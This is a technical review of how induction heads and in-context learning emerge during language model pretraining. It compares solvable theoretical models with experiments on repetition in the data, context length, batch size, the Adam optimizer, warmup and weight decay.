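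No induction head formed when 30% of chunks contained repetition. Among the other seven settings, a higher share of chunks with repetition made the rise steeper (rank correlation $\rho = 0.93$, $p = 0.002$) and the final heads stronger. The rise also started somewhat earlier, but not significantly ($\rho = -0.64$, $p = 0.12$). Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition affects the slope and that the number of tokens per update affects the start.

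Seven settings are few for that conclusion, since the correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Whether the experiment could have detected a shift depends on how large a shift the theory predicts. An induction head doesn't improve predictions on a chunk without a repeated pair, so in the simplest version of the theory the gradient is proportional to the share of chunks with repetition. Raising that share from 40% to 100% should then make the start 2.5 times earlier. Seeds at this context length differ by about 15%. With that much noise, a 2.5-fold shift would typically give a correlation of about −0.9, which seven runs would usually detect. The observed −0.64 is about what a 1.4-fold shift would give. The result therefore counts against a proportional shift, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

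Excluding the 30% run removes the case in which the delay may have been longest. If the induction head in that run was only slow to form, the run should be counted as the latest of eight, which changes the correlation to about −0.76, with $p \approx 0.03$. If an induction head is never worthwhile with so little repetition, the result instead suggests a threshold, which the theorem of Musat and colleagues doesn't predict.

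The change in slope is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant only speeds up training by that factor, so on a logarithmic time axis, which the reported slopes appear to use, the curve should shift left and keep its shape. In the experiment, the curve instead became steeper and started in about the same place. Part of the extra steepness presumably comes from the stronger final heads, since a curve that rises further in the same time has to be steeper.

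A comparison between datasets also suggests that the effect of repeated pairs on the start is less than proportional. The Pile, on which Pythia was trained, has roughly four times as many repeated pairs per token as the web text in the GPT-2-style runs. The small web-text runs imply an emergence point of 330 updates for Pythia, which a proportional effect would reduce to about 80. The observed point is near the full law's figure of 390, or somewhat later. Pythia's different architecture and learning-rate schedule could also affect the timing, but a fourfold advance should still have been visible.

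The theory may overestimate repetition partly because it counts how often a pair returns but not how often the first token returns with a different successor. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text based on natural word-pair statistics, varying *frequency*, the chance that a token has occurred before in the context, and *reliability*, the chance that its earlier successor then follows again. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. In the recall task, reliability is always 1, so only the number of repetitions matters.

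These two averages are not enough to predict whether induction heads form in real text. In the artificial text, induction heads never formed at a reliability of 0.1. Yet they do form in natural text, where the average reliability in 64-token chunks is only 0.07. The artificial text spread repetition evenly across tokens, whereas natural repetition is probably concentrated in names and set phrases, which an induction head could learn to pick out.

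### Order

Earlier studies cited by Aoyama and colleagues support the prediction that models memorise pairs before they form an induction head. In those studies, induction heads emerged after the models had learned common word pairs.

The order in which the parts of the induction head form is more contentious. In the minimal model of Muşat and colleagues, the previous-token link forms last, whereas researchers who followed small language models through training have reported that previous-token heads form in a stage before the induction heads. The two findings are compatible because the reports concern attention patterns, and in the minimal model too, the previous-token pattern sharpens before the induction pattern.

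The disagreement is about how far apart in time the two patterns sharpen. In the minimal model and in the recall experiments, they sharpen almost together, so there is no separate stage between them.

Ordinary text could produce such a stage because previous-token heads help prediction there even if no induction head uses their output. Musat and colleagues point out that most words depend on the words immediately before them and on a few relevant passages further back. A previous-token head lets the model predict from the last two tokens instead of one. In the recall task, by contrast, the token before the query carries no information about the answer, so the previous-token link helps only through the second-layer match.

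In the equations, this would add a separate reward $r$ to the growth of the previous-token link:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx r + \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

With untrained attention, $r$ should shrink only as $1/N$, because local prediction needs just one attention pattern. The gradient for the match shrinks as $1/N^2$, so in long contexts the previous-token link should grow first. This explanation is an inference from the structure of the task. It could be tested by training on text in which the last two tokens predict the next one no better than the last token alone. If the explanation is right, the separate stage should disappear.

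If the explanation is right, it also helps resolve the conflict over context length. Once a previous-token head exists, only the second layer's attention is still diluted, so the estimate for text uses $g(i)/i$ instead of $g(i)/i^2$. The table compares the runs at a batch size of 16 with the resulting factor times 0.77, which is the benefit the law predicts from doubling the tokens per update.

| Context range | Theorem, per doubling | Adapted estimate, per doubling | Measured, per doubling |
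|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 256 to 1,024 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 4 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

The adapted estimate is still too high everywhere, but it is far closer than the theorem and reproduces the diminishing benefit of longer contexts. Using the measured effect of batch size between 16 and 128, which is 0.67 per doubling, would close much of the remaining gap. These adjustments were made after the measurements, so the agreement shows only that the theory and the data may be compatible, not that the theory successfully predicted the timings.

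### Model size and vocabulary

In the formula of Zucchet and colleagues, $d$ is the dimension of the data, not the width of the model, and in the recall task vocabulary size takes its place. The largest Pythia model in the study is about five times as wide as the smallest GPT-2-style model. If $d$ were width, the toy model's exponent of 0.5 would give 2.3 times as many updates over this range, and the exponent of about 1.3 from Zucchet and colleagues' trained transformers would give about eight times as many. The interval for model size allows at most about 1.9 times as many.

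Read correctly, the theory predicts that model size has little or no effect on the timing. In the minimal model, the embedding size doesn't affect it. Zucchet and colleagues also varied the architecture on their single-token regression task. The length of the plateau grew as the number of layers to the power 0.06 and the number of heads to the power 0.16. Going from 2 layers of 8 heads to 32 layers of 32 heads would make the plateau about 1.5 times as long, which is within the interval. They didn't tune the learning rate for each architecture, so it may account for some of this small effect.

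The observed timings agree with the theory's prediction that model size has no effect. The theory, in which the data determine the timing, could have failed badly here because the models compared span a wide range of sizes. But the test is not a demanding one, since many other theories would also predict no effect of size.

Vocabulary size appears in the fit but remains untested in pretraining. Changing the tokenizer would not isolate its effect, because that also changes how often token pairs repeat. On the same web text in 1,024-token chunks, the T5 tokenizer, with about 32,000 tokens, produces roughly 50% more repeated pairs per token than the Llama 3 tokenizer, with about 128,000. A smaller vocabulary could therefore make induction heads form earlier through repetition alone. The effect of memorisation is also untested. An experiment could randomly relabel the vocabulary for every document,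 which would prevent the model from memorising word pairs while keeping the repetitions within each document.

### Which kinds of prediction survive?

Of the predictions about timing, the order of events matches observations best. Models memorise pairs before they form induction heads, and previous-token heads form before induction heads or at the same time. But the theory doesn't explain why previous-token heads form in a separate stage, and no pretraining study has checked the order in which the underlying weights develop.

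The predicted shape of the change matches the observed one only roughly. Language models show a plateau and then a marked rise in prefix matching. But in the solvable models nearly all of the change comes in about the last 1% of the plateau, while in the small models of Olsson and colleagues it was spread over roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Their checkpoints were close enough together to show this.

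Most of the predictions in *Scaling* don't match the observed timings. The predicted exponent for context length has the wrong sign at the batch sizes where the measurements are good, and the theory probably overestimates the effect of repetition. Only the prediction that size has no effect matches the observations. The theory may still be right about context length for large batches, where the data are too coarse to tell.

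None of the solvable models usably predicts the actual update at which in-context learning emerges. The minimal model has a plateau of about $2.5N^2$ time units. Taken literally, with $N = 512$ pairs and the learning rate of 0.0005 from the GPT-2-style runs, that comes to 1.3 billion updates, while the measured figure for a context of that length is about 3,200.

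## Which assumptions of the solvable models fail in language model pretraining?

Nearly all the assumptions fail, but most of these failures don't stop the same circuit from forming. Replacing a toy model with a full transformer changes how steeply the plateau grows with data dimension and sequence length. Unreliable repetition in the data has a larger effect. In the solvable models, when a token A reappears, the token that followed it earlier is always the right answer. Small transformers formed no induction head when trained on data where this was rarely true.

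| Assumption | What happens without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or tiny initial weights | Plateaus shorten and can disappear | Changes timing |
| Merged keys and queries | Linear attention can show several drops instead of one | Changes timing and shape |
| Fixed value maps, orthogonal embeddings | Small models still form the same circuit | Harmless for the circuit, effect on timing unknown |
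| One head per layer | Plateaus lengthen slightly | Nearly harmless |
| No feed-forward layers or layer normalisation | The recall exponent for context stays near 2 | Probably harmless, except that feed-forward layers can memorise |
| Layers trained in stages | Joint training finds the same circuit | Harmless for the circuit, but fixes the order in advance |
| Population loss | Larger batches need fewer updates | Changes timing |
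| Loss only on the final token | Longer contexts cost much less, by a rough estimate | Changes exponents |
| One task at a time | Learning can still converge | Effect on timing unknown |
| Interchangeable tokens | Skewed frequencies help when repetition is barely sufficient | Can change the outcome |
| The context always holds the answer | Induction heads may never form | Changes the outcome |

### Initial weights, matrices and embeddings

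Transformers start from random weights rather than zero, but the proof that training stays in a small subspace applies only to a model that starts inside it. Musat and colleagues (2026) note that they haven't proved that training moves towards the subspace from outside. In their experiments it did, and restricting a two-layer model to four dimensions gave nearly the same training curves. Random initial weights therefore seem not to affect which circuit a two-layer model ends up with, though they do affect the timing, as the experiments on linear attention showed. The related assumption that attention starts out uniform is realistic for transformers.

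Real models also train keys, queries, values and output matrices separately, and add every head's output to the same residual stream. Muşat and colleagues trained a small model of this kind on a recall task with 32 tokens. The trained weights had the same three parts as their simplified model, so the simplified matrices lead to the right circuit. It is less certain that they also give the right timing, because separating keys from queries changed the plateaus in linear attention.

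Orthogonal embeddings are impossible at realistic sizes. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, and the small GPT-2-style models of Aoyama and colleagues have 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions. The 2026 theory also gives each head's output its own subspace. With $H$ heads per layer, information can take $(H+1)^\ell$ routes through $\ell$ layers, and each route needs separate dimensions. Two layers with one head each have four routes, while Pythia 1B, with 16 layers of 8 heads, has about $2 \times 10^{15}$. The assumption is usually defended on the grounds that random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, but the remaining overlaps add interference, which the timing formulas leave out.

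### A full transformer on the regression task

Zucchet and colleagues tested several assumptions at once by training a two-layer transformer, with four heads per layer and MLPs, on their single-token regression task with the Adam optimizer. They placed the relevant token at a random position in each sequence and marked it with an extra input feature, so the model had to find it by content. They left out layer normalisation, which made the task harder.

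The loss still stayed flat and then dropped, and a power law still described the length of the plateau:

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.76\; d^{1.29}\; T^{0.80}\; B^{-0.80}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the data, $T$ the sequence length and $B$ the number of times the relevant token appears. The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.995$), but the exponents differ from those of the toy model.

| Quantity doubled | Exponent, toy model | Effect on plateau | Exponent, transformer | Effect on plateau |
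|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dimension | 0.49 | × 1.4 | 1.29 | × 2.4 |
| Sequence length | 0.99 | × 2.0 | 0.80 | × 1.7 |
| Repetitions in the sequence | −0.99 | × 0.50 | −0.80 | × 0.57 |

The matching exponents for length and repetition are less informative than they look, because the fitting formula contains only the ratio $T/B$. The change in the dimension exponent matters more. Going from 64 to 256 dimensions doubles the plateau's length in the toy model but multiplies it by six in the transformer.

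The power law did not hold for repetition across sequences. The transformer still learned faster when one token was relevant in many sequences, especially in high dimensions, but no simple formula fitted the times. Measurement was part of the difficulty, because the speed of learning after the drop varied so much with the amount of repetition that Zucchet and colleagues had to use a different loss threshold to mark the end of the plateau.

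In further experiments, changing the number of layers and heads had little effect on the exponents, but changing the task had more. The exponent for length was 0.58 when the relevant token was at a random position and 0.29 when it was at a fixed position. Marking the token made no difference once its position was fixed. Plain gradient descent on a one-layer transformer gave exponents of 1.07 for length and 1.44 for dimension, so the optimizer explains much of the lower length exponent but not the higher dimension exponent.

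Even with Adam and the same version of the task, the length exponent was 0.80, 0.70 or 0.58 in different sets of runs, so researchers can't apply a single value to a language model. These results also weaken Zucchet and colleagues' idea that the recall task's exponent of 2.25 is the sum of a contribution from each attention pattern. The previous-token head finds its target by position and the matching head by content, so adding the exponents measured separately for these two kinds of attention would give about $0.29 + 0.58 = 0.87$. Learning the two patterns together, or some other feature of the recall task, must make the exponent much larger.

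### Feed-forward layers and layer normalisation

In 2026, Musat and colleagues extended the symmetry argument for small subspaces to the two components their main model omits. The argument relies on relabelling tokens and shifting positions.

Layer normalisation is fairly easy to include, because relabelling the tokens in the paper's setup changes neither the mean it subtracts nor the standard deviation it divides by. The trainable scale and offset that follow must also respect the symmetry. Feed-forward (MLP) layers are harder to include. Their hidden units must split into one group for tokens and another for positions, and the argument relies on a treatment of trainable value matrices that the paper only sketches.

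The argument for feed-forward layers also appears to have a gap. In this theory, shifting a position rotates its vector, but the layer applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. Such a function gives consistent results when the coordinates are reordered, but not when the vector rotates. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves $(1, 0)$ unchanged, but turns the same vector rotated by 180 degrees, $(-1, 0)$, into $(0, 0)$. The extension to feed-forward layers is therefore plausible for information about tokens but unproven for information about positions. Even a complete proof would only show which values the weights can reach, and would not predict how long they take to reach them.

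The recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues are better evidence about timing. Their transformers had four layers, with MLPs and layer normalisation, and the exponent they found, 2.25, is close to the 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived without either component. The experiments didn't compare models with and without these components, so they could have missed small effects. MLPs can still delay the induction head indirectly, through memorisation.

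### Training the layers together

Some earlier proofs simplify the problem by training one component at a time while the rest stay frozen. Muşat and colleagues name two examples. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) showed that a two-layer transformer can learn to model Markov chains in context through staged training. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) showed that an induction head can emerge after three gradient steps.

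Such proofs show that gradient descent can find each part, but not which part would form first in ordinary training, because the theorist has already chosen the order. The later three-parameter model has no preset order, and all its parts are trained together.

Joint training also works in larger models. In the four-layer recall transformers, the third layer learned to copy the previous token and the fourth learned to match the query, both during the same drop in the loss. All the heads within a layer learned similar patterns, so extra heads were mostly redundant. This supports the theory's use of one head per layer.

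### Batches, losses and tasks

The solvable models are trained on the population loss, which leaves no role for batch size, but batch size affects when in-context learning emerges in language models. They also compute the loss only on the final token. This exaggerates how much long contexts hinder learning, because a language model also learns from the early positions.

Language models also learn many tasks at once. Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, studied a limited version in which the examples in one prompt follow several linear rules. They proved that gradient flow on a single linear-attention layer still reaches the lowest possible loss from suitable initial weights. But the proof doesn't give a plateau length, and the mixture contains only regression problems, so the result doesn't show how unrelated tasks would compete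 for the same attention heads.

### Burstiness and unequal frequencies

The idea that in-context learning depends on such properties of the data owes much to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), who trained transformers to classify images from a few labelled examples in the prompt. According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, three properties favoured in-context learning over in-weights learning: burstiness, variation among images within a class, and classes whose membership changed. Only a Zipfian distribution of labels, in which a label's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, produced strong in-context and in-weights learning at the same time.

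The solvable models can represent burstiness as a stronger gradient, but a Zipfian distribution violates the symmetry between tokens that their proofs need, because swapping "the" with a rare surname changes the distribution of the text. Musat and colleagues approximate this distribution by splitting tokens into common ones, which are interchangeable with one another, and rare ones, which get new random embeddings in every sequence. This captures the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar words, but not the gradual decline in frequency between them.

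### How much reliable repetition does an induction head need?

The 60 models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on artificial text give an estimate. Every sequence had 64 tokens. The first half followed natural word-pair statistics but never used a token twice. In the second half, the sampling procedure reused earlier tokens with probability $P_A$ (the frequency). After a reused token, it repeated that token's earlier successor with probability $P_B$ (the reliability).

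They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the best prefix-matching score of each model:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\!\left[4.299\,(0.472 \ln P_A + 1.251 \ln P_B + 2.322)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The curve passes through 0.5 when the bracket is zero, which gives the boundary

$$P_B = 0.156\, P_A^{-0.378}$$

The required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.16 at 0.9. If reliability halves, frequency has to rise about sixfold to compensate. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, slightly below the boundary, so the formula marks the middle of a transition rather than the exact point where heads disappear.

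Swapping the values of frequency and reliability isn't a careful enough test of whether reliability matters more. Aoyama and colleagues treat the swapped settings as having equal numbers of repeated pairs, but their published sampling procedure doesn't keep them equal. When the procedure repeats a successor, it also reuses a token, which creates another chance to repeat a pair, so high reliability produces long copied passages. A calculation from the procedure gives repeated pairs at about 40% of positions in the second half when frequency is 0.1 and reliability is 0.9, but only 9% when the values are swapped.

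Another comparison still supports the conclusion that reliability matters beyond the number of repeated pairs. An induction head formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, even though repeated pairs occur at only about 4% of positions. None formed at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, where repeated pairs are more than twice as common. However, the fitted exponents partly reflect how the procedure generates text.

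The boundary doesn't transfer directly to natural language. The formula requires a reliability of about 0.20 at the average frequency of web text in 2,048-token chunks. The actual average reliability is 0.17, but induction heads still form, probably because natural repetition is uneven.

### Why a boundary differs from a delay

In the theorems of Musat and colleagues, memorisation and burstiness change the speed of training but not its direction, so an induction head still forms even if they delay it.

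Low reliability can remove or reverse the gradient toward an induction head. Suppose the model's weights already give B a probability of 0.12 after A. If B follows a repeated A only 10% of the time, an induction head that raises B's probability makes the prediction worse, and further training won't help. The sampling procedure makes this more likely, because B was already a common successor of A in the natural statistics and the procedure avoids it by design at low reliability.

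The distinction matters for forecasting a training run because a formula for a delay predicts when the head will form in every setting, including settings in which it never does. We can't tell from the 60 models which kind of failure occurred, because they trained for a fixed number of tokens and a head that needed twice as long would look the same as one that could never form. Longer runs near the boundary could separate the two explanations. If the boundary moved as training continued, at least some of the failures would be delays. The theorems also omit weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and could turn a weak but useful gradient into a permanent failure.

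### Languages without dependence between neighbouring tokens

For their third experiment, Aoyama and colleagues built nine synthetic languages with 10,000 tokens each. The languages differed in whether the overall token frequencies were Zipfian, uniform or bell-shaped, whether each token affected the next, and whether tokens belonged to categories with similar successors. Such categories require tokens to affect their successors, so only nine of the twelve combinations are possible. The researchers used each language at three levels of repetition.

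| Frequency and reliability | Six languages with dependence between neighbours | Three languages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Induction heads only in the Zipfian language with categories | No induction heads |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Induction heads in all six | No induction heads |

It is surprising that induction heads fail to form in the languages without dependence between neighbouring words. These languages contain no fixed word pairs to memorise, so the theory of competition predicts that induction heads form more easily in them. Transformers do form induction heads in the recall task, which has no fixed pairs either, so dependence between neighbours can't be a general requirement.

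One possible explanation is that learning ordinary word pairs trains the embeddings and output weights that an induction head later uses. The solvable models start with usable embeddings, and the recall task needs far fewer tokens. Extrapolating the recall fit from 256 to 10,000 tokens makes the plateau about 18 times as long, so induction heads may have been able to form in these languages, but only later in training. Using other measures, Aoyama and colleagues also found partial induction-like behaviour in some of the high-repetition languages without dependence.

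In the languages with dependence, the basic statistics depend only on the current token, so knowing the token before it is useful only for exploiting repetition. Induction heads still formed in these languages when repetition was frequent and reliable. Previous-token heads may form early in natural text because they also help with local prediction, but induction heads can form without that benefit.

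## How do Adam, warmup and learning-rate schedules change the timing?

Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, shortens plateaus most where gradients are smallest. It therefore weakens the dependence on context length that the solvable models predict, and in one induction task it eliminated that dependence. Warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, should delay induction heads, but nobody appears to have measured how warmup, peak learning rate or decay changes their timing in a language model. The learning-rate schedule differed between the runs used to fit the batch-and-context law, though correcting for this changes the law's exponents only slightly.

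### Gradient flow as a clock

For plain gradient descent with small steps, the elapsed flow time is the sum of the learning rates used so far. Each update during warmup or late decay therefore adds less flow time than an update at the peak learning rate.

Even without Adam, the learning rate has a practical limit, because training has to remain stable where the loss curves most sharply. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, with $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, the curvature is about 1/4096 at the start and 1/64 at the end, and it peaks while the loss is dropping. A constant learning rate that keeps training stable during the drop is therefore much smaller than the plateau alone would allow.

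Adam breaks the clock more thoroughly, because it changes the relative speed of different weights and of different periods in training.

### What Adam does to a small gradient

For each weight $\theta$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

$$m_k = \rho_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\rho_1)\,g_k, \qquad v_k = \rho_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\rho_2)\,g_k^2$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \epsilon}$$

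The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at $g$, then $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so the weight moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whether $g$ is 0.01 or 0.00001. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) explains that theorists therefore often replace Adam with sign descent, which moves every weight downhill by $\eta$.

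A single weight $u$ that starts at a small value $\delta$ and has to reach 1 illustrates the effect on a saddle point. If the gradient has size $su$, gradient descent needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/(\eta s)$ updates. If three small factors multiply one another, as in linear attention with separate keys and queries, the gradient has size $su^2$ and gradient descent needs about $1/(\eta s \delta)$ updates. Sign descent needs about $1/\eta$ updates in both cases. The table uses $\eta = 1$ for gradient descent and $\eta = 0.01$ for sign descent.

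| Setting | Gradient descent, gradient $su$ | Gradient descent, gradient $su^2$ | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.001$ | 690 | 100,000 | 100 |
| $s$ halved | 1,380 | 200,000 | 100 |
| $\delta$ ten times smaller | 920 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The absolute numbers depend on the chosen learning rates, but the pattern down each column doesn't. Sign descent also makes the drop in loss less abrupt. Halfway through the wait, 25% of the drop has happened, compared with 0.1% for gradient descent in the first column.

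Real Adam doesn't escape every saddle this easily. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) reports 10,000 Adam runs from each of two kinds of saddle. Adam quickly left saddles where the loss curves downward in some direction, but took many more epochs to leave saddles with no such direction. Linear attention with separate keys and queries starts near a saddle of the slow kind, because it multiplies three small factors and such a product has no curvature at zero.

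### Gradient noise limits the effect

In real training, each batch gives the true gradient $g$ plus noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2/B$ for batch size $B$, then $\hat v$ settles near $g^2 + \sigma^2/B$, and the average step is about

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2 + \sigma^2/B}}$$

With little noise, the step is the full $\eta$. When noise dominates, as it can on a plateau, the step becomes $\eta g\sqrt{B}/\sigma$. This is proportional to the gradient, as in SGD (stochastic gradient descent), but it also grows with the batch size.

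Experiments on language models are consistent with this. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) compares Adam with SGD plus momentum on 12-layer transformers, with batch sizes from 4 to 512 and learning rates tuned for each optimizer. At a fixed number of steps, Adam's advantage grew with batch size. With small batches and long enough training, SGD did better.

Noise can also help a model leave a saddle point. Staib, Reddi and colleagues showed in *Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2019) that adaptive methods rescale the noise to be roughly equal in all directions, which helps the model escape faster.

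### Plateaus under Adam and SGD

Zucchet and colleagues measured the difference on their single-token regression task, using a transformer with one layer and one head. They tuned the learning rates by hand and kept them constant, at 0.005 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. The fitted plateau lengths, in steps, were

$$\text{SGD: } 6.42\,d^{1.44}\,T^{1.07} \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } 1.45\,d^{1.31}\,T^{0.57}$$

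For $d = T = 32$, these formulas give about 38,500 steps for SGD and 980 for Adam. Making the sequence four times longer multiplies the SGD plateau by 4.4 but the Adam plateau by only 2.2. On the hardest versions of the task, SGD was almost a hundred times slower than Adam. The size of the gap depends on how well each learning rate was tuned, but the difference in exponents is harder to attribute to tuning.

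Under pure sign descent, we would expect the timing not to depend on sequence length $T$. Noise may explain why some dependence remains under Adam. Under untrained attention, the relevant vector's contribution shrinks as $1/T$, but the random remainder shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. After Adam divides by the noise, the signal for the output weights still falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, which by itself would give an exponent of 0.5. This argument ignores the attention weights, so the closeness of 0.5 to 0.57 may be partly luck.

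In *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024), attention also moved much earlier under adaptive updates. Around step 600, it had almost converged under sign descent and Adam, but was only starting to leave its initial value under gradient descent.

The gap between SGD and Adam is also large in language modelling. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), small models trained on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps reached a loss of 7 to 9 with SGD and 4.1 to 4.4 with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. In one comparison, the best SGD loss was still 46% higher than AdamW's after 20,000 steps, even with a learning rate at least 100 times larger. A formula for plateau length under plain gradient descent therefore can't give a realistic number of updates for a language model.

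### Induction heads under AdamW

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ran the most direct test in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer attention models on ten-state Markov chains and timed the jump from using single-token counts to using pair counts, which requires an induction head.

For sequences of length $N$, their gradient-flow theory predicts a plateau that lasts for a time proportional to $N/\log N$ if the loss counts only the final prediction, and to $N/(\log N)^2$ if it counts every position. Both grow far more slowly than the recall task's $N^2$ plateau. With only ten states, the current token appears many times earlier in the sequence, and more often as the context grows, whereas the recall task has only one relevant pair.

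The initial signal is still weak. The untrained first layer blends all earlier tokens, so at position $i$ the previous token is over-represented by only about $1/i$. Averaged over the sequence, this gives the second layer a gradient of order $(\log N)/N$.

With SGD, a less constrained model with trainable embeddings, queries, keys and values followed these scalings. With AdamW and a loss at every position, the plateau was about the same length for every $N$. Gibson and colleagues explain that a factor multiplying the whole gradient appears in both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so it cancels in their ratio. When the loss counted only the final position, the timing still depended on $N$, which they attribute to noise from the batch size of 64. The predicted scaling also failed for rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating queries and keys and are common in recent language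 models.

Longer contexts don't delay the formation of induction heads in language models as gradient flow predicts. This is less surprising given that language models also train with an adaptive optimizer and a loss at every position.

Adam also cancels the predicted effects of memorisation and burstiness, because they too multiply the induction head's gradient by a constant. For the experiment that varied the share of text chunks with repetition, gradient flow predicts that the start time changes by a factor of 2.5, while noise-free Adam predicts no change. If the noise comes from the same chunks as the signal, the signal-to-noise ratio grows as the square root of their share, and the predicted factor is 1.6, close to the 1.4 that would match the measured correlation.

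### Warmup and peak learning rate

Studies of warmup usually measure loss. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) varies warmup and peak learning rate across runs of different lengths and finds that longer warmup slows early progress but makes higher peak rates usable. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) does measure when early transitions occur, but in a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct corrupted sequences. In a single-seed test, a 384-step warmup delayed one transition more than the others but didn't change their order. The test didn't measure induction heads.

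The sum of learning rates over training steps may still be a usable measure of training time for comparing schedules under Adam. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) trains a simplified attention model at three learning rates. The Adam curves roughly coincide when plotted against learning rate times steps, though less closely than the SGD curves.

Suppose this clock holds, and an induction head would take $U_0$ updates at the peak rate. A linear warmup of $W$ updates then gives

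$$U = U_0 + \frac{W}{2} \;\text{ if } U_0 \ge \frac{W}{2}, \qquad U = \sqrt{2WU_0} \;\text{ otherwise}$$

In the second case, the head forms before warmup ends, so a higher peak learning rate may not change when it forms. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) suggests that larger peaks need proportionally longer warmups. Doubling both the peak and the warmup length leaves the early learning rates unchanged.

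The small models of Olsson and colleagues had a warmup of about 1,430 updates. The batch-and-context law predicts that in-context learning emerges in them after 360 updates. Adjusting for warmup with the formula raises this to about 1,010 updates, or 1.1 billion tokens. That is near the start of the observed window of 1 to 3 billion tokens, so warmup alone could explain why the law's prediction was too early. This assumes that the peak learning rates were similar.

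The same calculation works less well for Pythia, whose published settings also specify a warmup of about 1,430 updates. Starting from the 330 updates that the small runs imply, the calculation predicts the first bend at about 970 updates, but it seems to come at 390 or somewhat later.

Pythia's peak learning rate also falls from 0.001 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. On this clock, the larger model should form induction heads almost three times later, but there is no sign of this delay in the measurements. The larger model's width may compensate. It is eight times as wide, and under sign-like updates many small weight changes add up across the width, so the same learning rate changes the attention scores more. The finding that model size has no effect on timing may therefore depend on the common practice of lowering the learning rate for wider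 models.

### Weight decay

Weight decay affects SGD and AdamW differently. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) compares them on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. All three seeds trained with AdamW memorised the training examples by about step 200 and generalised by about step 3,000. No seed trained with plain SGD had memorised them after 20,000 steps, because the decay outweighed the raw gradient. The comparison used a single configuration with a decay coefficient of 1, ten times the value in the runs of Aoyama and colleagues.

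AdamW applies weight decay after normalising the gradient. If the average normalised step is a fraction $r$ of the learning rate, a weight stops growing when it reaches $r/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight can grow to 10 if every step is the full learning rate in the same direction ($r = 1$), so decay hardly affects the plateau. But if noise cuts $r$ below 0.1, the weight can't reach 1. Weight decay could therefore prevent an induction head from forming when useful repetition is rare, though no experiment has tested this in a language model.

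### Does the schedule distort the batch-and-context law?

Aoyama and colleagues trained every GPT-2-style model on a billion tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.0005, warmup over the first 1% of training and cosine decay. The number of updates was a billion divided by $BC$, where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context size, so the length of the schedule changed with both variables in the law.

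The table shows this for the six configurations with three seeds. The last column is the sum of the learning rates up to the emergence point, divided by the peak learning rate, assuming linear warmup and decay to zero.

| Batch size | Context size | Total updates | Warmup updates | Emergence point | Share of run | Equivalent updates at peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 977,000 | 9,770 | 20,300 | 2% | 15,400 |
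| 16 | 256 | 244,000 | 2,440 | 6,700 | 3% | 5,500 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 61,000 | 610 | 3,200 | 5% | 2,900 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 30,500 | 305 | 2,900 | 9% | 2,700 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 7,600 | 76 | 970 | 13% | 920 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 1,900 | 19 | 810 | 43% | 700 |

At the shortest context length, warmup takes up almost half of the time before induction heads form. At the largest batch size, the learning rate has already fallen to 62% of its peak when they form. But they form anywhere between 2% and 43% of the way through the schedule, so they don't appear at a fixed point in it.

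Refitting the law to the last column changes the batch exponent from −0.47 to −0.48 and the context exponent from −0.59 to −0.52. If the summed learning rate is the right measure of training time, the schedule accounts for about a ninth of the context effect and none of the batch effect.

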